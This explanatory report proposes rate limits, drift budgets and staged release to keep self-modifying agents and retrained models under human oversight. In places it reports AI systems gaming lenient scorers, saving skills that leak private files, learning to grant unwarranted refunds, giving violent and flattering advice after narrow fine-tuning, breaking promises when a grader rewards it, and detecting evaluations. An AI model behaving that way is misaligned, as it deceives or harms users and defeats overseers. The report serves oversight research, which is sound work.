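*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a similar gate. The agent may edit its own prompts, tools, skills, memory and procedures, but not the *kernel*, the part of the system that does the scoring. Each proposed edit may touch at most 12 files. The kernel tests the edit on tasks the agent could learn from and on others kept separate. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is no more than 1.5 times that of the current version. An important addition is that if the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit until a person has reviewed it.

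The rule holds back the best results for human review because a sudden large gain can mean that the agent has found a way to cheat the test. Ganesan reports four incidents in which agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within a single round. Even a legitimate gain of that size means that the system has changed a lot in one step. The rule therefore directs reviewers' limited time to the edits where a mistake would matter most, though it would still miss a cheat that raised the score by 0.2.

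Small losses can also add up, because this gate compares each edit only with the current version. Ten edits could lower the score by a total of 0.3, and five that each raised costs by half would make the system more than seven times as expensive. The Self-Healing Harness partly avoids this by comparing each stored case with its score when first saved, which limits cumulative drift for those cases.

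There is little evidence so far on how Ganesan's gate performs. The system tried once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the playbook on cost.

### The Two-Gate rule

An agent that tries enough edits will eventually find one that does well on a test by luck. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives the conditions a gate must meet to prevent this. It considers a system that learns from examples to make predictions and can also change how it learns. Let $R(h)$ be the true error of version $h$, which is its average error on all the data it could encounter, and let $\hat{R}_V(h)$ be its error on a validation set of $n_V$ examples kept out of training.

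Under their *Two-Gate* rule, a new version has to pass two checks. The validation gate requires

$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error that chance is likely to cause in a validation score. $\varepsilon_V$ counts twice because chance may have lowered the old version's score and raised the new one's.

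The capacity gate requires every new version to come from a family of possible predictors, chosen in advance, whose *capacity* is at most $K(m)$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. Capacity here is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A family with very high capacity can fit almost anything, including noise. Capacity also affects the validation gate, since $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly proportional to

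$$\sqrt{\frac{K(m) + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}},$$

where $\delta_V$ is the accepted chance that the validation scores mislead by more than $\varepsilon_V$.

With high probability, every edit the rule accepts lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, however many edits the agent tries. The final version will also be nearly as good as the best one of its type, and the remaining gap shrinks as the training data grow relative to capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that some cap on capacity is necessary, because if capacity can grow without limit, no such guarantee can hold for every possible source of data.

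The guarantee also limits how many edits the gate can ever accept. If the system starts with a 30% error rate, the best possible rate is 10%, and $\tau$ is two percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten edits.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The examples must be drawn independently from a source that never changes, and the validation set must be separate from the training set. People must fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation results. Within each permitted type, the system must choose the predictor that best fits its training data. Either the agent must be unable to weaken the gate, or any change to the gate must preserve the same cap.

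A working agent violates some of these assumptions, because its tasks change over time and its own actions affect which tasks come next. Wang and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the capacity of an agent that changes several parts of itself at once. The rule also needs a lot of evidence. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 validation examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.1 if one ignores constants and the $\delta_V$ term, so an edit would have to cut the measured error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. The Self-Healing Harness bases its decisions on five sessions at most, so no similar guarantee applies to it. Like any limit, the rule does not protect against changes that its measure leaves out.

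### Quality gates and true rate limits

These gates check whether each edit is good enough but don't limit how quickly edits can be made, so an agent with enough good edits could pass fifty in an afternoon. The Self-Healing Harness kept an average of 78 rules per run and had no daily maximum. Ganesan's limit of 12 files restricts the size of each edit, but the agent can propose another as soon as the last one has gone through.

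*MemSkill* (2026) describes a system that learns how to manage its own memory, with a limit on how fast it can change. The system changes its skills only at set intervals, and only a limited number each time. It saves a copy of its skills after every round and returns to the best earlier copy if the new one performs worse. These measures are meant to keep learning stable. The paper reports steady improvement, but that result doesn't show how much the rate limit contributed.

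A rate limit is useful on top of a quality gate because some flaws appear only in use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save skills while doing a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone else asks for the standard scripts, and the agent sends out that person's files too. All 21 tested combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm during harmless tasks in a new session.

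The researchers also varied when the malicious tasks came. During the learning period, agents did harm on 40.7% of the harmless tasks when the malicious ones came early and 19.8% when they came late, even though the finished skill libraries were about equally dangerous. An unsafe skill is revealed only when the agent uses it in later tasks. If an agent adds new skills faster than it uses the old ones, overseers will see few warning signs before it adds the next batch.

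Spacing out the edits also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Das and colleagues could show that learning had caused the failures they found, but not which change had caused them. To show that, they would have needed a second agent that was identical except for that change. If an agent makes one edit at a time and saves a copy of itself before each, the saved copy is that second agent.

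One way to combine the two kinds of control would be to let the agent propose any number of edits, test them all, and put only the best few into use each day, no more than the overseers can review. The agent would still improve almost as much if most of its gains came from a few edits, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Limiting memory

Memories are harder to control than rules because there are more of them and most look like plain records of events. The simplest limit is a write quota, such as 20 new memories a day. It would keep the total small enough for someone to read, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how much an agent has changed.

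For example, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. No plausible quota on new memories would have excluded the single memory of that refund.

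Mao and colleagues found something similar with skills. In the two combinations where they varied the number of malicious tasks, agents did harm in 16.0% of new-session tasks after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came with the first three.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o became less safe the more memories it retrieved for each task, even though every memory was harmless by itself. So there is better evidence for limiting how many memories an agent reads at once than for limiting how many it writes.

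Expiry dates remove memories after a fixed time. They should help with one problem Das and colleagues saw, where agents acted on stale information or on a fact that had lost the note explaining when it applied. But warnings can expire too, so a memory such as "never send this client's records by email" would need to last longer than a note about last week's meeting.

Periodic consolidation, which merges duplicates and removes entries that seem unimportant, has the same weakness. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could add many entries that closely resemble a safety restriction, so that consolidation merges or deletes the original. The agent then has no record that the restriction existed, and only a person can restore it. Ordinary updates can also push out useful memories. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that protecting memories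 that had proved useful cut the average loss of ability on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. Overseers could protect safety restrictions in the same way, or keep them in a file that the agent can't edit.

Overseers could also let the agent store facts freely and review only entries that act as rules. Das and colleagues found that failures after changes to instructions often came from phrases such as "always" or "all future", which turned a solution to one task into a general policy and overrode earlier safety instructions. Software could flag such wording for human review, but it would miss the refund case, because that agent's memory stored past conversations and ratings and the agent worked out the rule for itself.

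Measuring drift by behaviour therefore makes more sense. Overseers can give the agent a fixed set of test requests at regular intervals and compare its answers with those from the last reviewed version. Shao and colleagues' test every ten rounds would have caught the refund problem soon after it began. They used only ten test requests, and a real deployment would need many more, including some that could lead the agent to take shortcuts. If the answers have changed too much, overseers can reset the memory to a reviewed copy and add back the useful entries one by one.

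### What an agent loses by learning less

The agents in Das and colleagues' study completed about a third more tasks after learning, and a ban on learning would prevent that gain. But in one of the nine combinations of model and editable part, the agent's new tools made it worse at later tasks than its frozen copy.

Safety measures can also make an agent too cautious. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents stored memories of refusing harmful requests. This prevented most of the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents succeeded less often at harmless tasks, apparently because they had learned to refuse too readily.

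Mao and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on this trade-off. Their system checks each new skill when the agent writes it. One model rates the risk, and another may delete or narrow unsafe steps but can't add anything. The system then tracks how each skill performs in use, retires those with bad records, and removes the least valuable ones when the library is full. A second version protects useful steps more carefully. It accepts a repaired skill only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks. Otherwise, it quarantines the original, which can return later.

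| Treatment of the skill library | Harm during harmless tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Limits based only on usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Limits based on usefulness and safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| The same, protecting useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

In the second row, removing skills that weren't useful made the agent much more capable and prevented more than half of the harm, without any safety check. An agent that keeps everything it writes is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much limits reduce performance. Compared with the second row, the safety checks reduced completed work by 20 to 31 percentage points and prevented another three or four points of harm. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It probably is if the agent might leak passwords, and probably isn't if it might choose a clumsy file name. Each figure is based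 on only 150 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 5.3% is just two tasks.

Testing adds expense and delay. The Self-Healing Harness raised total spending by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent had to wait while the software scored each turn. The delay may not matter for an overnight coding job, but a customer waiting for an answer would notice it.

### What rollback can't undo

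Instructions, skills and memories are files, so overseers can restore an earlier version in seconds, but they first have to know which version was sound. A flaw may sit unused for weeks before it causes trouble, and by then every recent copy contains it. Restoring an older version discards more of what the agent has learned.

Removing only the bad entry can be hard because the agent may have built later entries on it. Mao and colleagues found that once an agent had saved an unsafe step, the step survived later rounds of learning that mixed in harmless tasks, even as the skills containing it otherwise improved. A useful log therefore has to record which earlier entries each new one came from, so that overseers can also find and remove entries derived from the bad one.

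Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a faulty skill has sent private files to an outside address, deleting the skill doesn't bring them back, and the owner has to replace every password they contained. Nor does it reverse refunds already paid, recall emails already sent or restore files deleted without a backup. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can't rule out failures of this kind. Their testing can even cause them, because when the system can't rerun old sessions, it tests a new rule by letting it influence real ones.

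Checking an agent's actions before they take effect would cover part of this gap. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those caused by tools and skills, where the reasoning often looked harmless and the fault was in the code. A stricter rule would require a person to approve any irreversible action by an agent that had changed since its last full review. An agent that edits itself several times a day would need approval almost constantly, which would give its operators a practical reason to let it change less often.

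## How often and how far a model may be retrained

People can read the changes to an agent's instructions and memories, but not the changes that retraining makes to a model's weights. To limit retraining, overseers need another way to measure how much a model has changed, and a reference version to compare it with.

### Limiting a single update

Developers already control how much training changes a model. The *learning rate* sets how much the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and developers can also stop a run early. But the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect, so limiting the change in the model's answers is often more useful.

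The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For any prompt $x$, a language model gives each possible response $y$ some probability. The KL divergence compares the probabilities from the new model, $\pi$, with those from a reference model, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence compares how likely a response is under the new model with how likely it is under the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it has no upper limit. Developers usually also average it over many prompts.

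To keep a model near the reference, developers add the divergence to the quantity that training tries to minimise. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the result as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D_{KL}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ for the errors on the new task. If $\lambda$ is zero, the model can move anywhere. If $\lambda$ is large, it stays close to the original even when that means learning little.

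Developers adopted this penalty to keep training stable. Kaczér and colleagues note that it helps prevent overfitting, where a model memorises its examples without learning the general pattern, and reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the task. Using the penalty to keep a model close to a version that overseers have checked extends that purpose. The penalty does not cap how far the model can change, because a big enough gain on the task can outweigh it.

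*STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) makes the penalty work more like a limit on how far the model can move from the reference. The software raises $\lambda$ whenever the model is further away than allowed, and lowers it once the model is back within the limit. It measures the distance between weights instead of the KL divergence, and was tested on image classifiers, not chatbots. After 100 image tasks in a row, a model trained with a standard method had less than 1% accuracy across all of them, while the same model trained with the limit had 73%.

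### Moving and fixed references

Suppose a company allows each update a KL divergence of at most 0.02 on any prompt. That number means little by itself, but it can be converted into a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any kind of response. This distance is 0 for identical models and 1 for models that never give the same response. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory,

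$$TV(\pi, \pi_0) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)} = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1.$$

If the old model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 3% of the time, the new one does so at most 13% of the time.

Suppose the company makes ten such updates and measures each from the version before it. In the worst case the distances add up, so the bound after ten updates is $10 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. No two models can be further apart than that, so the bound no longer restricts the model. If the company instead measures every update from the original version, the bound stays at 0.1 however many updates it makes.

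A model that gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time could reach 90% in ten updates, even if each update keeps the KL divergence from the previous version below 0.02. If the same limit applied to divergence from the original model, the rate could rise only to about 16%.

Successive updates don't usually all change a model in the same direction. Li and colleagues moved their reference after every task, and the model still kept most of what it had learned over 100 tasks. But a company that trains repeatedly on the same signal, such as user ratings, may well keep changing its model in one direction for a long time.

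A fixed reference can't protect anything the model learned later. *HERD* (Sun, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) therefore limits the model's distance from both the previous checkpoint and the original model. After a small language model was trained this way on 25 tasks in sequence, its average score on general abilities had fallen by 6.3 points, compared with 20 to 25.5 points for most of the other methods that updated the weights. HERD differs from those methods in several ways, so the two limits may not account for the whole gap.

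The effect of a 0.02 limit also depends on whether developers measure divergence per token or per response. Many systems calculate it for each *token*, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If each of the 500 tokens in a response contributes 0.02, the divergence for the whole response is 10, and Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on how much the probabilities of whole responses can change.

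Averages can hide large changes as well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes KL divergence from a base model, averaged over prompts from some task, as a measure of how much a checkpoint has forgotten. An average of 0.02 could mean a divergence of 2 on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their limits to whichever group of prompts has changed most. In one of the models they used for comparison, correct answers to a set of science questions fell from 94 to 15, which would barely have affected an average over all the tasks.

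### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Even a careful measure of distance doesn't show whether a change is harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on programming answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

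*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and got a stronger effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o but consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They point out that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. *Persona-Model Collapse in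 Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four large models tested less aligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, such as response length. The effect seems to be real in large models but hard to predict, so overseers can't safely decide in advance that a training set is too small or too narrow to matter.

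Kaczér and colleagues tested whether limits on training prevent it. They fine-tuned a small open model on four sets of subtly bad answers, then asked it unrelated questions. The table shows the percentage of its replies that were misaligned.

| Bad answers about | No limit | KL penalty | Penalty on internal change | 5% selected safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
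| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty, which discourages the model's outputs from diverging from the original model's, removed about 90% of the misalignment. The penalty on internal change, which limited how far the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) could move from the original, had almost no effect. Each result comes from a single run, and a stronger penalty on internal change might have worked better.

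The KL penalty also stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. When the researchers swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, the model learned to solve 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The model learned to answer questions in Faroese equally well with or without the penalty, so the problem may be confined to tasks that contradict what the model already knows.

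Mixing in selected safety examples worked about as well and didn't block learning. But it doesn't limit how far the model moves, and it may hide some of the damage. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, as in the insecure training examples, the figure was 22.3%.

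Retraining can also seem to repair a model without fully doing so. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their standard questions. But Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code and still found misalignment when a prompt contained coding cues. Overseers who re-test a model therefore need to know what its latest training data was, so that they can include some prompts that resemble it.

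Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most direct evidence that less training can be safer. They tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that models had learned an average of 93% of the new task before misalignment appeared. The last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, so no fixed number of steps would have suited every model. They had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the original. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

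### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

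The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good trial results.

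By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then changed its review rules so that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a release, even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates.

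A minimum time between updates probably wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o from becoming more flattering, since it had received only five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Releasing the changes one at a time would have made the cause easier to find, but each version might have seemed only slightly more flattering than the last. Comparing the model with the version before all the changes would have shown their combined effect, if someone was measuring flattery. A KL limit might have shown that the model had changed a lot, but people would still have had to work out whether the change was for the worse.

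### Testing during training

A company that tests only the finished model may not find out when a problem began. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the software that scores its answers.

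Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants a high score behaves the same as one that wants to do what they intend. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on different invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

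The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model could therefore look more honest after training on an ordinary honesty test, if it guessed that the test rewarded honesty.

The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints when averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, although the trend was unclear on some sets. These results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and safety training might have changed them.

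In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as after release. That would use a lot of review capacity, since the coding-style tests alone required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. A company could run lighter tests on every saved checkpoint and keep the resource-intensive ones for a few fixed points, or for when a lighter test shows a sudden change. One possible lighter test comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, which they associate with a "toxic persona", sometimes revealed misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did.

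Checkpoint tests also lose value if developers train against them. If a team keeps adjusting a run until the honesty score improves, the model may only have learned to pass the honesty test. People who have no part in the training should therefore hold some of the tests.

### A rule for how often to retrain

These findings suggest a rule that limits both how often a company retrains a released model and how much the model may change before a full review.

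1. The company keeps a copy of the last fully reviewed version and uses it as the reference.
2. It waits a minimum time between updates, long enough to run a short set of tests and see how people use the latest version.
3. Before each update, it measures the distance from the reference on a fixed set of prompts, sorted into groups so that a large change in one area isn't averaged away.
4. If the distance is within a set *drift budget*, the company may release the update after the short tests.
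5. If the update would exceed the budget, the company holds it back for a full re-test. A version that passes becomes the new reference.

Suppose the budget allows the model to respond differently to 5% of the test requests. The first update changes 2% of the responses, and the second brings the total to 3.5%. A third update would raise the total to 5.5%, so it has to wait for a full re-test, even though it is no bigger than the first.

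*RADE* (2026) gives a simple way of counting such changes. It calculates the probability that two versions handle a request differently, for example because one answers it and the other declines or passes it to a person:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$. The formula compares consecutive versions, so for a drift budget the company would need to replace $g_t$ with the last reviewed version. It also can't detect a worse answer of the same kind. GPT-4o went on answering people's questions in April 2025, only with more flattery, so this count might have shown almost no change.

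The company would therefore need to score the content of the answers too. *SAHOO* (2026) combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution into one index of drift. A single index is convenient for a budget, but overseers can learn little from it about what has changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. A budget could include a separate limit for each kind.

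The size of the budget is largely a matter of judgment, although some laws set a point at which a modified model needs a new assessment. A company could start with a small budget and increase it if several full re-tests in a row find nothing that the short tests missed.

Under this rule, the reference moves after every full re-test, so a model could still change a lot over ten reviews, with each set of reviewers accepting a little more than the last. It would help to keep the original version as a second, fixed reference, as Sun and colleagues' system does, and to use written standards that don't change between reviews.

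### Models that never stop learning

In *continual learning*, a model keeps updating its weights as it works, so there may be no obvious time to review it. The company can save copies at intervals and review those while the live model keeps changing.

This sets a maximum speed. Suppose a full re-test takes $R$ days, the drift budget is $B$ and the model drifts by $v$ a day in a constant direction. By the time reviewers approve a copy, it is already $R$ days old, and it has to serve as the reference for another $R$ days while they test the next one. The live model can therefore be $2R$ days ahead of the last reviewed version, so it stays within budget only if

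$$v \le \frac{B}{2R}.$$

With a budget of 0.1 in total variation distance and a two-week re-test, the limit is about 0.0036 a day. Halving the re-test time would double the limit. If the model changes faster than the limit, the company has to stop the updates until the reviewers catch up.

Two weeks may also be too long to go without tests. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on one task after another with no protection, its mathematics score fell from 0.89 to 0.18 within four tasks, and its instruction-following score fell from 0.82 to 0.33. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed the damage. Short tests need to cover several abilities and run after every update.

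Overseers could also use Sun and colleagues' system to space out changes to the weights. The system first learns each new task as written skills and saved examples, then trains what it has learned into the weights in one step. Overseers could read the skills before that step and delay it if the drift budget had run out. The model could still use the skills in the meantime, although they would take up space in its prompts.

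### Urgent fixes

A minimum interval can do harm if it delays a repair. Under a strict two-week wait between versions, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o would have stayed in use for about ten more days. The simplest exception is to let developers return to a fully reviewed version at any time, since overseers have already approved it. Developers could also be allowed to make temporary changes to a model's instructions at once, as OpenAI did that Sunday night.

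Neither helps if the reviewed version has the same flaw. If someone found a way to extract dangerous information from every version of a model, the company might have to retrain it to fix the flaw. A drift limit could hinder this by keeping the model close to a version now known to be unsafe. Waiting for a full re-test would leave the flaw in place, but a rushed fix could cause new problems or only seem to work, as with the harmless examples in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

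One compromise is to let the company release the fix after the short tests, but count it against the drift budget and require a full re-test by a fixed deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the system would automatically return to the earlier version. If the earlier version has the same serious flaw, the company might have to switch off the affected feature instead. Companies would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the rule would also need to limit the number of exceptions or have someone outside the product team approve them.

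## Release frequency and staged release

Drift limits apply to a model that its developer keeps adjusting. Developers also replace whole models, and by autumn 2026 they were doing so every few weeks.

### How fast new models arrive

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. By November 18 it had released three more Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, for a total of four in seven weeks. The table lists the dates, along with an Anthropic release from the same period.

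| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity defenders first |
| Mid-October | Gemini 4 Argon | Paying users |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Paying customers |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Top-tier subscribers, paying developers and businesses |
| November 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google Cloud customers |
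| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud customers |

The November dates come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The sources for the earlier stages are Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026) and Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026).

Google had already begun releasing its cheaper models more often. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers May to early September. By the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the gaps between those four releases shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20.

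The pace surprised forecasters too. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* assumed that pretraining started on July 21. It gave June 15, 2027 as its middle estimate for general availability, with a 10% chance of a date before March 15. Argon reached paying users about five months before March 15. If pretraining did start on July 21, Google had about ten weeks to train and test the model before announcing it.

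Outside evaluators have often had less time than that. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it got access to OpenAI's o3 three weeks before its April 2025 release, and to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release that August. METR said it tested o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's safety report, Apollo received an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the model's release on February 5. Apollo saw so many signs that the model had detected it was being tested that it thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

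If evaluating a model takes three weeks, one team would need twelve weeks to evaluate the four Gemini 4 models that Google released in seven weeks. Several teams could work in parallel, and a cheaper model may need fewer tests. But the same few organisations also evaluate other companies' models. Amodei's promise of employee-like access for evaluators should help, because evaluators already inside a company can start before a model is finished.

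A company can also save time by testing some versions less. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that this might leave out versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google now offers cybersecurity versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon.

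### The stages of a release

In a *staged release*, a company opens a model to successively larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. This limits how fast the number of affected people can grow.

| Stage | What the company measures | What permits expansion | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Test scores, and alerts from software that monitors the model's work | Scores meet limits set in advance, and staff can explain every serious alert | The model evades monitoring or uses access it wasn't given |
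| Selected testers | Dangerous abilities, and ways around the safeguards | The company has fixed the serious flaws and testers have tried again | Testers find a way to unlock a whole class of dangerous help |
| Small share of users | Failures and complaints, compared with the current model | Enough conversations to rule out a stated failure rate | Failures are clearly more common than with the current model |
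| General access | Misuse, incident reports and effects over months | No larger group remains | The company can't contain a serious harm with a narrower fix |

Google's release of Carbon followed parts of this pattern. In Google's internal coding environments, high-severity misalignment alerts fell by almost 80%. An outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, produced no successful attacks, compared with a 0.7% success rate against Argon. These measurements are useful for the first stage, although alerts could also fall because a model has become better at avoiding them.

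Whether a model passes can depend on the measure used. Google found that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, but Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, notes that Carbon invented answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. A company that picks its test after seeing both results can justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

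At the second stage, Google gave Carbon only to defenders in its Fairwind Program. Besides allowing testing, this stage gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the organisations that get early access for this purpose. Google said the broad release would come "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and revised the guardrails, but this condition didn't specify what feedback would have delayed the release.

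Defenders had access to Carbon for 13 days before its general release. That may be enough time to find a flaw in a hospital's software, but hospitals often need longer to install the fix. Neon was released in the opposite order, with Google Cloud listing general availability on November 18 and the version for approved defenders on November 23.

The next group was large but not random. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that consumer access started with a plan costing at least $100 a month, and that Google gave no date for cheaper plans. People who pay that much probably use the model heavily for work, so they are likely to find faults in long coding tasks but would reveal less about how the model treats a lonely teenager. A random 1% of all users would be a better sample, and Google could compare them with people who still had the old model.

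### Mythos, Fable and a sudden withdrawal

Anthropic used a longer restricted stage for its Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations in early April 2026, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this public release came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

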